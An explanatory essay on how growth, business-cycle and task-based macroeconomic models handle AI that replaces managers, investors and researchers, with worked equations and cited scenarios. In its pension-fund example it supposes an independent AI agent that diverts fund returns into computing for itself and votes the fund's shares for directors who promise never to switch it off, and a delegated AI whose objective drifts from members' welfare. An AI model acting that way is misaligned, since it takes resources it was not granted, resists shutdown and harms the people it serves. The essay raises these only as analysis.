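# Can standard macroeconomic models represent AI that replaces managers, investors and researchers?

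## Who makes the decisions in a standard macroeconomic model

Macroeconomics is the study of how much a country produces, how fast that amount grows, how it divides between wages and the income of owners, and why it sometimes falls. Economists study this with models, which are small systems of equations in which households and firms respond to prices. AI usually enters such a model as better technology, or as a kind of machine that does work people used to do. Hadfield and Koh (2025) observe in *An Economy of AI Agents* that economists have so far treated AI largely as a tool that firms adopt in production. But an AI system could also make decisions, such as which suppliers a company uses, how to invest people's savings or which experiment to run next. Whether a model can represent this difference depends on who made those decisions in the model before AI was added.

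Three families of models matter here. Business cycle models trace how an economy of forward-looking households and firms adjusts to unexpected shocks. Task-based models divide production into many tasks and assign each to labor or capital, whichever does it more cheaply. Endogenous growth models treat new technology as the product of research within the economy. All three share a core that goes back to Robert Solow's 1956 growth model.

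### The core equations

The aggregate production function relates a country's total output to what goes into it:

Y = A K^α L^(1−α)

Y is output in a year, K is capital (machines, buildings, software), L is labor, and α is a number between zero and one. One percent more capital raises output by about α percent. Doubling both capital and labor doubles output. Adding more of only one brings smaller and smaller gains.

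A is total factor productivity (TFP), which economists calculate as the part of output that the quantities of capital and labor do not explain. *The Facts of Economic Growth* (Jones 2015) splits it into the stock of knowledge and a term, M, for anything else that affects productivity. The letter refers to both "measure of our ignorance", an old description of TFP, and "misallocation", meaning capital and workers in the wrong places. In Jones's accounts, US output per hour grew 2.5 percent a year from 1948 to 2013, and TFP accounted for 2.0 percentage points of that. His method also credits TFP with growth from the extra capital that firms install because technology has improved, so TFP's share is larger than in the traditional accounting.

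A second equation describes how capital accumulates:

K(t+1) = sY(t) + (1−δ)K(t)

Here s is the share of output that households save, and δ is the share of capital that wears out each year. Suppose output is 100 and capital is 300, roughly the ratio Jones reports for the United States. If households save 21 percent of output and 5 percent of the capital wears out, the economy gains 21 units of capital, loses 15 and starts the next year with 306.

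The labor share is the part of output that goes to workers. When firms compete for workers, the wage equals the output that one more worker would add. With this production function, that is (1−α)Y/L, so total wages are (1−α)Y. With α at 0.4, workers receive 60 of the 100 units and the owners of capital receive 40. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, also put the labor share at 60 percent today. The two payments use up all the output, leaving no profit. Acemoglu (2024) concludes from this, in a set of MIT lecture slides titled *14.452 Economic Growth*, that "ownership of firms does not need to be specified".

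On a balanced growth path, output and capital grow at the same constant rate and income shares stay fixed. In the example, capital grew by 2 percent. If output also grows by 2 percent, to 102, the ratio of capital to output stays at three and the same growth can repeat the next year. With a constant workforce, the extra capital contributes 0.8 percentage points of that growth (0.4 times 2), so growth in A has to contribute the other 1.2. If A stayed constant, each addition to capital would raise output by less than the one before, until saving only replaced worn-out capital and growth stopped.

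Economists build their models to have such a path because American income per person has grown at about 2 percent a year for nearly 150 years. Jones acknowledges that the conditions under which one production function can represent a whole economy are very stringent and that nobody believes they hold, but notes that the function has proved useful for interpreting the data.

### Who decides what

In Solow's original version, nobody decides how much to save because the saving rate s is a given number. Acemoglu warns that judgments about welfare in this model should therefore be taken with "a grain of salt". Later versions replace the number with a representative household, a single consumer who stands for everyone, owns the capital, works and saves. This household sets its saving by an Euler equation, which compares consumption today with consumption tomorrow, and rents its capital to firms.

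The representative firm takes the wage and the rental price of capital as given and chooses the amounts of labor and capital that maximize its profit. In the example, one more unit of capital would add 0.4 × 100/300, or about 0.13 units of output, so the firm has no reason to rent more or less capital when the rental price is also 0.13. Because the firm can change both amounts freely, it can solve the same problem each period without considering past or future periods.

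In the basic model, technology (A) is determined outside the model. Acemoglu identifies this as a major assumption, under which A is free, no firm can stop another from using it, and one firm's use does not reduce what is available to others. In models that include researchers, an ideas production function describes how their effort increases A.

| Decision | Who makes it in the model | Who makes it in practice |
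|---|---|---|
| How much to save | The representative household, or nobody if s is a fixed number | Households, pension trustees, company boards |
| Which firms get the capital | Nobody; K is one stock with one rental price | Fund managers, bankers, finance departments |
| How many workers and machines to use | The representative firm | Managers |
| How to organize the work | Nobody; the production function already gives the most that the inputs can yield | Managers and workers |
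| What to research | Nobody in the basic model; firms or researchers in endogenous growth models | Scientists, research directors, funders |

Solow came to dislike what others built on his model. Solow (2008), in *The State of Macroeconomics*, objects that the dominant approach assumes a single immortal person who is consumer, worker and owner at once, and whose wishes the industrial side of the economy carries out. Actual economies also contain managers, investors, pensioners and bankers, who have different goals and information. Solow (2010), in *Prepared Statement*, told a committee of the US Congress that a model with a single decision-maker has "no conflicts of interest, no incompatible expectations, no deceptions".

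Other economists thought Solow's complaint was out of date. A blog post in reply, *solow in grumpy old man mode* (2010), argues that most serious macroeconomic research already uses many different agents and keeps the single household as a baseline for teaching. The field has since moved further in that direction. *Economic World Model* (2026) describes a newer class of business cycle models, HANK (heterogeneous-agent New Keynesian), that adds differences across households to the older framework. The reply answers part of Solow's complaint, because households that differ in wealth and income can want different things from economic policy. But adding these differences does not by itself put anyone between households and their capital, or anyone inside the firm.

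### The missing managers

Managers appear only indirectly in the core model. Their working hours are part of L, and Korinek and colleagues count management among the cognitive occupations, along with professional, sales and office jobs. The results of managers' judgment are part of A, since a well-run company produces more with the same people and machines. But no symbol represents the decision-making itself. The model assumes that the firm always finds the best combination of workers and machines without anyone spending time on the search.

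Standard models have no role for fund managers. The household owns the capital directly, and capital is a single uniform stock, so there are no investments to choose between. Korinek and colleagues do not model saving decisions explicitly. In their model, the supply of capital rises with its return along a fixed schedule.

The economist William Baumol complained for four decades that standard theory also leaves out the entrepreneur. "The theoretical firm is entrepreneur-less", he wrote in 1968, a line that Gunter (2012) uses as the epigraph to *A Simple Model of Entrepreneurship For Principles of Economics Courses*. Baumol later argued in *Entrepreneurship and Innovation* that this is because the theory describes repeated decisions in a company that already exists and is fully grown, and by that stage the entrepreneur has finished the job and left.

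Other parts of economics study who should make decisions. In their research agenda *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal draw on Friedrich Hayek's argument that the knowledge needed for economic decisions is scattered among shopkeepers, carpenters and farmers. They expect economic organization to change as AI makes information far cheaper to process, but leave open which decisions will become more centralized.

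The core model therefore has no person for AI to replace. This omission also biases any comparison with people against AI. The model's firm already makes perfect decisions for free, so even an AI that ran companies better than human managers could only match it or do worse. Much of the case for handing decisions to AI is that actual managers make mistakes.

Mistakes in allocating capital can show up as lower TFP. If the example economy has two identical firms, each with half the workers and 150 units of capital, they produce 50 each, or 100 in total. If whoever allocates the capital instead gives one firm 200 units and the other 100, while the workers stay where they are, the first produces 56.1 and the second 42.5. Total output falls to 98.6 with the same total capital and labor, so a statistician would record a 1.4 percent fall in TFP. This split cannot occur in a model with one representative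 firm, so an economist who wants to include the loss has to lower A by hand.

### Three cases, and one pension fund

"AI makes the decision" can describe quite different arrangements. In a pension fund, for example, workers contribute during their careers, trustees oversee the fund for them, and professional managers choose its investments.

In the first case, the managers stay, and AI forecasts returns, compares companies and drafts trades for them to approve. Here *AI performs a decision task*, but people set the objective and can reject the result. Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, calls such a system a tool and sums up the outlook of classical welfare economics, the theory of when markets serve people well, as "humans choose, tools do not".

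Suppose instead that the trustees tell an AI to provide good pensions at a sensible level of risk and leave the choices to it. The AI is then a *delegated AI decision-maker*, which has discretion and is meant to serve the members' goals. Its working objective may differ from those goals. For example, an AI that learned to maximize quarterly returns might take risks that a member two years from retirement would refuse. Perrier writes the difference as D = U − W, where U is the AI's objective and W is the welfare of the person it acts for. The subtraction is meaningful only if U and W are measured on the same scale.

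Hadfield and Koh call such a gap between human preferences and AI choices a wedge. They doubt that careful instructions can close it, because instructions, like contracts, can't cover every contingency. In their analysis of AI that shops for consumers, market prices still reflect what people want even when each shopper's AI makes small mistakes, provided that every buyer is small and the mistakes are independent and average out to zero. Pension funds that all used the same AI system would be unlikely to meet these conditions, because their mistakes would be in the same direction.

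The remaining possibility is an *independent AI agent*, which acts on its own ends and may control resources. Such a system might spend part of the fund's returns on computing capacity for itself, or vote the fund's shares for directors who promise never to switch it off. Perrier also has a category called "agent", but it refers to a system whose own welfare counts when economists judge the economy. The pension example doesn't depend on this, because an AI can divert money whether or not it has any welfare. Perrier also separates the power to act from the question of whose welfare counts.

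The fund's legal documents could be identical in all three cases. The cases differ in whose objective guides the choice and who ends up with the income.

### A test for the models

A model represents a replacement if the replacement changes some variable or equation in the model in the right direction. For simplicity, the pension fund holds all 300 units of capital in the example economy.

When AI performs a decision task, the fund uses fewer hours of analysts' work, so L falls, and more computing, so K rises. Output per hour goes up if the AI is cheaper than the people it replaces. The core model captures all these changes in the right direction, but it treats the AI like a machine replacing any other kind of work.

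If an AI that invests for a household puts too much of the portfolio into the wrong firm, the capital stock K stays at 300 and the saving rate s stays at 21 percent. A model with a single representative firm cannot represent this mistake, because nothing in it changes. In a model with two firms, output correctly falls, to 98.6, but a bad harvest or a new regulation could cause the same drop. If the AI takes more risk than the household's members want and the risk pays off, output may not fall at all, even though the members would have refused the gamble. Representing that case requires separate preferences for the members and the AI, and the core model has one household with one set of preferences.

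The numbers are most misleading when the AI agent is independent. Suppose it keeps 5 of the 40 units of capital income each year and invests them all in machines it controls. Output is still 100 and the labor share is still 60 percent. The members and other households now receive 95. They still save 21 percent of what they receive, so they consume 75 instead of 79. Total investment rises from 21 to almost 25, so capital grows to 310 instead of 306. Households own 305 units of that capital and the AI controls the other 5. An economist who fitted the core model to these figures would find a saving rate of 25 percent and wrongly conclude that the representative household had become thriftier.

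## Business cycle models, which treat AI as a productivity shock

The core growth model describes long-run trends. To explain why output rises in some quarters and falls in others, macroeconomists add a household that plans under uncertainty and a technology level A that moves at random, which gives the real business cycle model. Kydland and Prescott (1982), in *Time to Build and Aggregate Fluctuations*, fitted the original version to quarterly postwar US data to explain how much output and related series fluctuate. Central banks now use larger models descended from it, and their economists have begun to represent AI in these models as a change in A.

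### One plan for the whole economy

The model is easiest to write as the problem of a social planner, an imaginary person who makes every choice for everyone. The planner chooses consumption C, work L (as a share of available time) and next quarter's capital K so as to

maximize E Σ β^t [log C(t) + ψ log(1 − L(t))]

E stands for the expected value. The number β is slightly below one, so the future counts a little less than the present, and ψ is the weight on free time. The planner can't use more than the economy has:

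C(t) + K(t+1) = A(t) K(t)^α L(t)^(1−α) + (1−δ) K(t)

This is the core model's capital equation, except that the planner now chooses how much to save each quarter. A last equation describes technology:

log A(t) = ρ log A(t−1) + ε(t)

Here ε is a random shock that averages zero and ρ is the persistence of its effect. When ρ is 0.95, 95 percent of A's deviation from normal carries over to the next quarter, so a jump in A shrinks by half in about three and a half years.

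Fernández-Villaverde's lecture slides *Real Business Cycles* use this persistence and a typical shock of 1 percent to the efficiency of labor. Because labor has an exponent of 0.67, that equals a shock to A of about 0.7 percent a quarter, a common value in this literature. The other settings are β = 0.99, α = 0.33 and ψ = 1.75, and capital wears out at 2.3 percent a quarter. Without shocks, this economy settles at a steady state in which people work a third of their time, invest 23 percent of output and own capital worth ten quarters of output.

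The best plan satisfies an Euler equation:

1/C(t) = β E[(1 + αY(t+1)/K(t+1) − δ) / C(t+1)]

The left side is the benefit of consuming one more unit now, and the right side is the expected benefit of investing that unit and consuming the proceeds next quarter. If the two differ, the planner can do better by saving more or less.

Economists use the planner because households and firms trading in this model's competitive markets reach the same C, L and K. *Graduate Macro Theory II* (Sims, 2024) starts from the markets instead, with households that own the firms but do not manage them and take the firms' profits as given. This version separates owners from managers, but the separation has no effect on the solution because the managers' only job is to maximize profit, which is what the owners want.

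Dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models add frictions to this structure. In New Keynesian versions, prices and wages adjust slowly, and a central bank sets an interest rate. Because prices lag, a change in that rate also changes the real (inflation-adjusted) interest rate, which affects how much people spend and invest. Other versions add credit problems that amplify booms and recessions.

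### A permanent 10 percent rise in A

Suppose AI permanently raises A by 10 percent, which means setting ρ to one instead of 0.95. If α is one-third and output is initially 100, workers initially receive 66.7 and the owners of capital 33.3. Output immediately rises to 110 with the same machines and hours.

The extra output makes capital more profitable, so the household invests more until the return on capital falls back to its old level, which the Euler equation fixes at 1/β − 1 + δ. Since that return is αY/K, capital must eventually grow in the same proportion as output. Substituting this into the production function makes long-run output per hour proportional to A^(1/(1−α)), or A^1.5. Since 1.1^1.5 is 1.154, output rises from 100 to 115.4. Better technology accounts directly for 10 of the extra units and more capital for the other 5.4.

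Workers now receive 76.9 and owners 38.5, so both have gained 15.4 percent and the labor share is still two-thirds. Hours worked do not change either. In this model, the higher wage makes work more attractive, the higher income makes free time more attractive, and the two effects cancel in the long run.

Even a tenfold rise in productivity, A, would leave the labor share at two-thirds. The wage is (1−α)Y/L, so when a rise in A increases output per unit of labor, the wage rises in the same proportion. The model therefore cannot represent AI displacing labor, whether the labor is a driver's or a chief executive's. It has no involuntary unemployment and treats any fall in hours as a household's choice to work less. An economist who expects AI to take over work has to change α by hand, which assumes the displacement instead of deriving it from the model.

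### AI as news

Central bank economists have mostly studied what happens before AI raises productivity. *Can AI Optimism Raise Inflation?* (2026), by Miguel Faria-e-Castro and Serdar Ozkan of the St. Louis Fed, uses the bank's DSGE model to simulate a news shock, which is information that arrives today about future productivity. The paper starts from the gap between hopes for AI and the productivity data. US TFP growth, adjusted for how intensively firms use their workers and machines, averaged 1.11 percent a year from the debut of ChatGPT in late 2022 to the end of 2025, slightly below the historical 1.23 percent.

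In the experiment, households and firms learn that TFP will be substantially higher in four quarters. The economy's productive capacity hasn't changed yet, but households start spending the income they expect, and firms invest a little more to prepare. Output growth and inflation rise, and the central bank raises its interest rate. If the gains arrive on schedule, capacity grows, inflation falls back toward the 2 percent target and the bank can cut rates.

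If the gains do not arrive, the first three quarters look identical, because nobody knows yet that the news was false. Growth in output and investment then drops abruptly, while inflation stays high because demand has grown but capacity has not. In another scenario, the gains arrive but the central bank holds its interest rate constant throughout. Inflation then jumps further at the start and stays above target, because higher productivity also raises the interest rate at which policy neither stimulates nor restrains the economy.

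*What Can News Shocks Tell Us About the Effects of AI?* (Görtz, Gunn and Lubik, 2025), a Richmond Fed brief, estimates the response from past data instead. It uses a vector autoregression (VAR), a set of equations that predicts each variable from recent values of all the variables. The VAR covers ten quarterly US series from 1984 to 2019, including TFP, GDP, employment, wages and stock prices. A statistical procedure then finds the shock that explains the most movement in TFP over ten years. After such a shock, TFP barely moves for several quarters, starts rising after two to three years and peaks around year ten. GDP, consumption, investment, employment and inventories rise almost immediately.

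These data end three years before ChatGPT's release, so the estimate is an average over earlier technologies and applies to AI only if AI spreads as they did. The Richmond economists call the exercise a thought experiment and treat its results as qualitative because they cannot determine how large the AI shock is.

In *AI News Shocks and the Macroeconomy*, a working paper of the UK's Institute for Fiscal Studies, Evgenidis and Fasianos (2025) tried to isolate news about AI itself. They collected about 543,000 patents filed in the UK between 1982 and 2022, classified 1,165 of them by hand, and trained a program on most of that sample to sort the remaining patents. Firms may file more patents when they expect a boom, so the researchers removed the part of AI patenting that past patenting and the Bank of England's forecasts could predict, and used the remainder to identify unexpected AI news.

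After a typical shock of this kind, UK TFP rises within the same quarter and peaks at 0.15 percent above its previous path. Output rises by up to 0.3 percent and investment by up to 0.6 percent. Wages and hours also rise, and unemployment falls. The shocks account for about 16 percent of the variation in GDP over six years. Evgenidis and Fasianos take these results as early evidence that AI's productivity gains have outweighed its displacement of jobs.

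The two VAR studies disagree about timing. The Richmond procedure rules out any immediate response of TFP, which explains some but probably not all of the difference. When Evgenidis and Fasianos repeated their analysis with non-AI patents, TFP did not respond significantly for a year. They attribute AI's faster effect to software, which firms can deploy more quickly than new equipment.

Their measure of AI is noisy, however. On 291 hand-classified test patents, the program labeled 23 percent of the non-AI patents as AI and missed 15 percent of the AI patents. It then labeled about 190,000 patents in the full collection as AI. If its error rates were the same there, more than half of those are not AI patents. About half of the patents it labeled as AI concern computer vision and a third concern speech recognition, so falling unemployment after such inventions is weak evidence about AI that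 could run a company.

### Technology that nothing in the economy can change

In the technology equation, productivity (A) depends only on its own past and a random draw, not on capital, labor or output. Suppose a country with α at one-third adds 10 percent to its capital stock, all of it data centers whose AI systems do scientific research. In the model, output rises by 3.2 percent, the same as if the new capital were trucks. The investment has no effect on A, however many discoveries the AI systems make.

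Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan note that their St. Louis Fed model assumes TFP growth is "completely independent of current economic conditions". They suggest an alternative in which high interest rates could discourage firms from installing AI and so delay its benefits. AI that does research would add a stronger feedback, because higher output would pay for more AI systems doing research, which would raise TFP again. Endogenous growth models include an equation for this feedback.

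An economist could still enter AI's discoveries after the fact as a run of positive shocks, but the household in the model would not expect the run to continue. With persistence at 0.95, after a 10 percent rise in A, the household expects A to be only 8.1 percent above normal a year later and 1.3 percent above after ten years. If AI research keeps raising A, these forecasts are too low each time, although the model assumes the household knows how technology behaves. Setting ρ to one only reduces the error, because the household then expects each gain to last but does not expect further gains.

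Rising growth also breaks the usual way of solving these models. The equations have no exact solution on paper, so Fernández-Villaverde replaces each curve with a straight line that touches it at the steady state. The result is a simple rule for saving:

K(t+1) − K* = P (K(t) − K*) + Q z(t)

K* is the steady-state capital stock, z is the current deviation of technology from normal, and P and Q are constants. The household applies the same rule every quarter, which works well for small shocks around a fixed point. In the earlier example, a straight-line estimate of the long-run output gain from a 10 percent rise in A is 15 percent, close to the true 15.4. For a tenfold rise in A, the straight-line estimate is that output grows 14.5-fold, but the correct answer is 31.6-fold. Working in logarithms removes the error from the long-run output formula, but not from the saving rule.

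The method works with steady growth because economists can divide every variable by its trend and treat the result as a steady state. *Production, Growth and Business Cycles I* (King, Plosser and Rebelo, 1988) restricts both preferences and production to make this possible. If the growth rate keeps rising, there is no constant-growth trend to divide by, and the saving rule has no K* from which to measure deviations.

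Better algorithms can deal with part of this. Global methods calculate the household's rule over a wide range of values, while local methods calculate it near one point. *Comparing Solution Methods for Dynamic Equilibrium Economies* (Aruoba, Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez, 2003) compares the two. Global methods normally still look for one rule that holds at every date. But when the production function itself changes over time, the best decision depends on the date as well as on the state of the economy, as *A tractable framework for analyzing a class of nonstationary Markov models* (Maliar, Maliar and colleagues, 2020) explains. Conventional methods generally cannot solve such models, and that paper develops one that can. A better algorithm would still solve the same equations, though, so A would remain independent of research.

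### Why a perfect AI changes nothing

Suppose a household lets an AI manage its finances and choose its working hours, and the AI solves the planning problem exactly. Consumption, hours and capital follow the same path as before, because the Euler equation already describes an exact solution and the model has no term for who makes the decisions. The same holds for the firm, because the model also assumes it makes perfect decisions.

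*Economic World Model* cites several experiments in which AI systems learn to make household decisions by trial and error. One of them, by Tohid Atashbar and Rui Aruhan Shi (2023), uses a real business cycle model.

Real households make mistakes, and the standard model can miss the gains from AI that corrects them. In Fernández-Villaverde's model, the best plan is to invest 23 percent of output. If people invested only 18 percent, then in the long run they would own capital worth 7.8 quarters of output instead of ten, and output would be about 11 percent lower for the same hours of work. An AI that corrected their saving would eventually raise output by almost 13 percent and consumption by 6 percent. The standard model puts this gain at zero because it assumes that people already save the right amount.

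AI could still matter in these models by giving people better information. In the St. Louis experiment with false news, households plan optimally but believe the news. If their AI advisers recognized after one quarter that the productivity gains were not coming, the boom would be shorter and the correction smaller. Prices also adjust slowly in DSGE models, perhaps partly because people need time to review them. Software that repriced everything daily would weaken the central bank's influence over real interest rates. In either case, the economist has to choose how much AI changes the relevant parameter, because the models do not determine it.

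All of this assumes that the AI shares the household's preferences, the only ones in the model.

### AI as a separate kind of capital

Yango (2026), in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, addresses the fixed labor share. The model has overlapping generations, which means that young workers and retirees live at the same time and have different budgets. Its production function separates AI from other capital. Leaving out the differences between individual firms, it reads:

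Y = K^α [L^r + (φD)^r]^((1−α)/r), with r = (σ−1)/σ

D is the stock of AI capital, φ is its productivity, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between labor and AI. When σ is high, firms can easily replace one with the other.

More AI raises wages by increasing total output and with it the demand for labor, but it also lowers them by competing with labor. Yango shows that the first effect is stronger as long as σ is below 1/α, which is about 3. Suppose AI and labor start out contributing equally, and firms then double their AI capital while other capital and hours stay the same. With σ at 2, Yango's main setting, the wage rises by 6.6 percent. With σ at 5, it falls by 5 percent. Workers' share of the income that labor and AI earn together falls in both cases, from 50 percent to 41 percent in the first and 36 percent in the second. The basic model cannot produce these effects.

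The conclusion that AI raises wages therefore depends on σ, and Yango regards values above 3 as implausible. Most published estimates lie between 0.4 and 0.7, and the highest Yango cites is about 1.3. But these studies measured how easily ordinary capital replaced labor in the past, and Yango acknowledges that direct estimates for AI are scarce. Past machines could not negotiate a contract or choose an investment. An AI that could do most of a manager's work might well have a much higher elasticity, and the wage result reverses when the elasticity is high enough.

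Yango's model also has investment funds, which collect savings and divide them between AI and ordinary capital. They compete perfectly and maximize the value of their payouts, so the model is the same whether people or software run them. Firms can accumulate more AI capital, but this doesn't raise its productivity φ, which follows the same kind of random process as A. The persistence of φ is 0.85, so the gain from a good shock fades over time.

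### Language models inside a structured economy

*Economic World Model* uses a neural network, rather than an optimization problem, to determine how much households consume and work. The network was trained on US consumer survey records from 2014 to 2018 and tested on records from 2020 to 2024. The simulated and actual distributions of consumption overlapped by 94.9 percent. The network was much worse at predicting how individual households changed their behavior, doing only slightly better than predicting the average change for everyone. Its typical error was 88 percent as large as the spread in actual changes for consumption, and 94 percent for hours worked.

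In one set of tests, a language model chose tax policy for the simulated economy with the aim of raising GDP. It did so either unaided or after trying out candidate policies in the simulator. With the simulator it chose lower income taxes, people worked more, and GDP in 2025 was 8.9 percent higher than with its unaided choices. When told to maximize social welfare instead, it chose higher and more progressive taxes with the simulator. Welfare in the final year was 34 percent higher than with its unaided choices, and GDP was 11 percent lower.

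So in this economy it matters who decides and with what objective, because nothing guarantees that the decisions are the best ones. Other studies have used language models as households and as competing firms, but in this simulation AI makes only a few of the decisions. Firms still operate under perfect competition, and a representative firm produces output with the core model's production function, where Z is TFP. To simulate a pandemic, the researchers lowered Z by about 6 percent themselves and restored it a year later. The language model can affect GDP through taxes, retirement ages and the hours people work, but none of its decisions affect Z.

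## Task-based models, which treat a decision as one more task

An economist who expects AI to take over people's work has to change the labor share by hand in the business cycle models. Task-based models derive the change from the cost of having a person or a machine do each task. A task can be driving a truck or drawing up next month's work schedule, so these models can represent AI that takes over part of a manager's job.

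### How a task goes to a person or a machine

Joseph Zeira published the basic structure in 1998. Korinek and colleagues use a version with two main equations, shown here in simpler notation. One combines the tasks into total output:

Y = [Σ ω_i^(1/σ) y_i^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here y_i is the amount of task i that the economy completes, ω_i is the task's initial share of all spending, and σ is the elasticity of substitution across tasks. When σ is below one, extra output of one task is a poor replacement for another. The other equation describes a single task:

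y_i = a_i L_i + b_i K_i

L_i and K_i are the hours of labor and machine time that go into the task. One hour of labor completes a_i units of it, and one hour of machine time completes b_i. Because the two terms are added together, machines can replace people completely within a task.

If the hourly wage is w and an hour of machine time costs r, one unit of the task costs w/a_i when people do it and r/b_i when machines do. Firms choose the cheaper option, so capital takes over task i when

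b_i / a_i > r / w

Suppose a purchasing manager earns $60 an hour and can check six invoices an hour or negotiate a supply contract in five hours. An AI system costs $20 an hour to run, checks four invoices an hour and needs 20 hours for a contract. The AI is slower at both tasks, but it checks an invoice for $5, compared with $10 for the manager, so the firm gives it the invoices. A contract costs $400 with the AI and $300 with the manager, so the manager keeps the contracts. If the AI's running cost falls to $10 an hour, a contract costs $200 with the AI, and the firm gives it the contracts too.

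Ranking all tasks by b_i/a_i gives a single threshold that separates the tasks machines do from those people do. Automation moves this threshold. The labor share is no longer fixed, because it equals the share of spending on tasks that people still do. In 2018 Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo added the creation of new tasks for people, which can restore part of the labor share as machines take over older work.

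A firm that automates a task when a machine costs the same as a worker saves nothing at first. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, conclude that the gain comes later, because machines improve faster than people do. They estimate that if US private businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, 87 percent of TFP growth up to 2023 would not have happened. They used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to identify which tasks firms automated each year, a step they call "heroic". AI can also produce an immediate gain. If a new system does for $50 what cost $300 the day before, the firm saves $250 as soon as it switches.

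### Why free work in one task adds so little

With σ at 0.5, the value that Korinek and colleagues use, the output equation simplifies. If x_i is the amount of task i relative to its initial amount, then

Y / Y(initial) = 1 / Σ(ω_i / x_i)

Suppose AI makes an unlimited amount of certain tasks available for free, and that these tasks initially accounted for 10 percent of income. Their terms in the sum fall to zero, while the other terms still add up to 0.9. Output therefore rises to 1/0.9 times its old level, an increase of only about 11 percent.

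This calculation leaves the people who used to do the free tasks idle. If labor is the only input, they are 10 percent of the workforce. Once they spread across the remaining tasks, each of those tasks gets 11 percent more labor and output rises by another 11 percent, to 1.23 times the original.

| Initial income share of the tasks that become free | Output gain if freed workers stay idle | Output gain once they move to other tasks |
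|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 2 percent | 4 percent |
| 10 percent | 11 percent | 23 percent |
| 50 percent | 100 percent | 300 percent |
| 90 percent | 900 percent | 9,900 percent |

The remaining tasks are weak links that limit total output however abundant everything else becomes, so most of the gain arrives only when few of them are left. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) points out that a desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people could use in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive. Computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

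In slides for a talk with the same title, Jones asks how much richer the United States would be with infinite software. Software is 2 percent of GDP, so the answer is 2 percent. That matches the first row of the table when the freed workers stay idle. If the programmers found other work, the gain would be about 4 percent.

These results depend heavily on σ. When tasks worth 10 percent of income become free, a σ of 0.2 gives a gain of 3 percent if the freed workers stay idle and 14 percent once they move to other tasks. With σ at 0.8, the gains are 52 and 69 percent. At σ = 1, output would be infinite. Korinek and colleagues take their value of 0.5 from an estimate across three broad groups of occupations, and acknowledge that other estimates range from below one to above one. An estimate for broad occupations is weak evidence about decisions, because it doesn't measure how far extra work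 on a factory floor makes up for poor planning.

With weak links, bad work also lowers output more than good work raises it. If an AI took over decision tasks worth 10 percent of income and did them half as well, output would fall by 9 percent, while doing them twice as well would raise it by only 5 percent. If the AI did them a tenth as well, output would fall by almost half. Jones draws a similar conclusion about AI risk, because damage to one link can do great harm even while the benefits of strengthening links arrive slowly.

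### Acemoglu's small estimate and what came after

Jones and Tonetti report that in 2024 Acemoglu used a task model to estimate that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth over the next decade. The method relies on a theorem Charles Hulten published in 1978. In an efficient economy, a small fall in the cost of one task raises TFP by the percentage saved times the task's share of spending. Adding up these products over all the tasks AI affects gives the total.

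Korinek and colleagues write the sum as

rise in TFP ≈ 0.6 × m × d × a

The 0.6 is the labor share. The variable m is the pay-weighted fraction of people's work that AI can affect, d is the fraction of that work for which firms actually use AI, and a is the saving in each case, measured as a logarithm. If m is 0.2, d is 0.2 and a is 0.3, TFP rises by 0.7 percent. Large effects require several of these numbers to be large at once.

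Economists who accepted the method soon disagreed about the inputs. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's empirical choices and estimated a gain of 0.7 percentage points a year. That is about 7 percent over a decade, while Acemoglu's estimate implies less than 1 percent. Because the inputs are multiplied together, small differences in them can produce a large difference in the result. In the highest scenario that Korinek and colleagues consider for 2030, each of the three inputs is at most three times larger than in the lowest, but their product is 20 times larger.

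The formula is only an approximation for large changes, so Korinek and colleagues solve their equations exactly. They also let firms add capital in response to AI, so GDP rises by more than TFP. Their lowest scenario is slightly above Acemoglu's estimate. The disagreement has continued into 2026, with Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* citing weak links as a reason to expect small effects in the medium term, even if AI's abilities keep growing very rapidly.

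Hulten's theorem also applies only to an efficient economy, in which nobody could raise output by moving workers or machines elsewhere. An estimate based on it can count the savings when AI does a manager's paperwork more cheaply, but not the gains when AI corrects a manager's or investor's mistakes, because the theorem assumes there are none.

### The Anthropic Institute's scenarios

The most detailed recent application is a set of three scenarios that Korinek and colleagues published in September 2026 through the Anthropic Institute, part of the company that develops the AI model Claude. The economists used Claude as a research and writing assistant, and they measured how much work AI already affects from records of Claude's use. They publish all the equations, so readers can check the algebra, but the values for 2030 are assumptions. They assign no probabilities to the scenarios.

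The model divides workers into those in cognitive occupations, including management, and everyone else. Cognitive occupations employ 62 percent of workers, and AI affects only their tasks. When firms use AI for a task, it either automates the work, which then counts as capital, or helps a person do it faster. New tasks replace some of the automated ones.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
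| **Assumptions for 2030** | | | |
| Work that AI can affect (m) | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Cases in which firms use it (d) | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Rise in productivity where they do | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that automates | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| **Results at the start of 2030** | | | |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth per year (2% without AI) | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
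| Labor share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Wages in cognitive jobs compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wages in other jobs compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers (2.9% without AI) | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

The fall in the labor share follows from the assignment rule. In the extreme scenario, firms use AI for 30 percent of the work people used to do, and it automates 90 percent of that, or 27 percent of the total. People earned 60 percent of income, so about 16 percentage points move to capital, however little the firms save. Two smaller effects partly offset each other. Spending on the remaining human tasks rises because they are weak links, but capital also becomes more expensive and takes a larger share. The labor share ends up 15 points lower. Since GDP is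 about a third higher, workers as a group earn about what they would have earned without AI, and the owners of capital receive nearly all of the gain.

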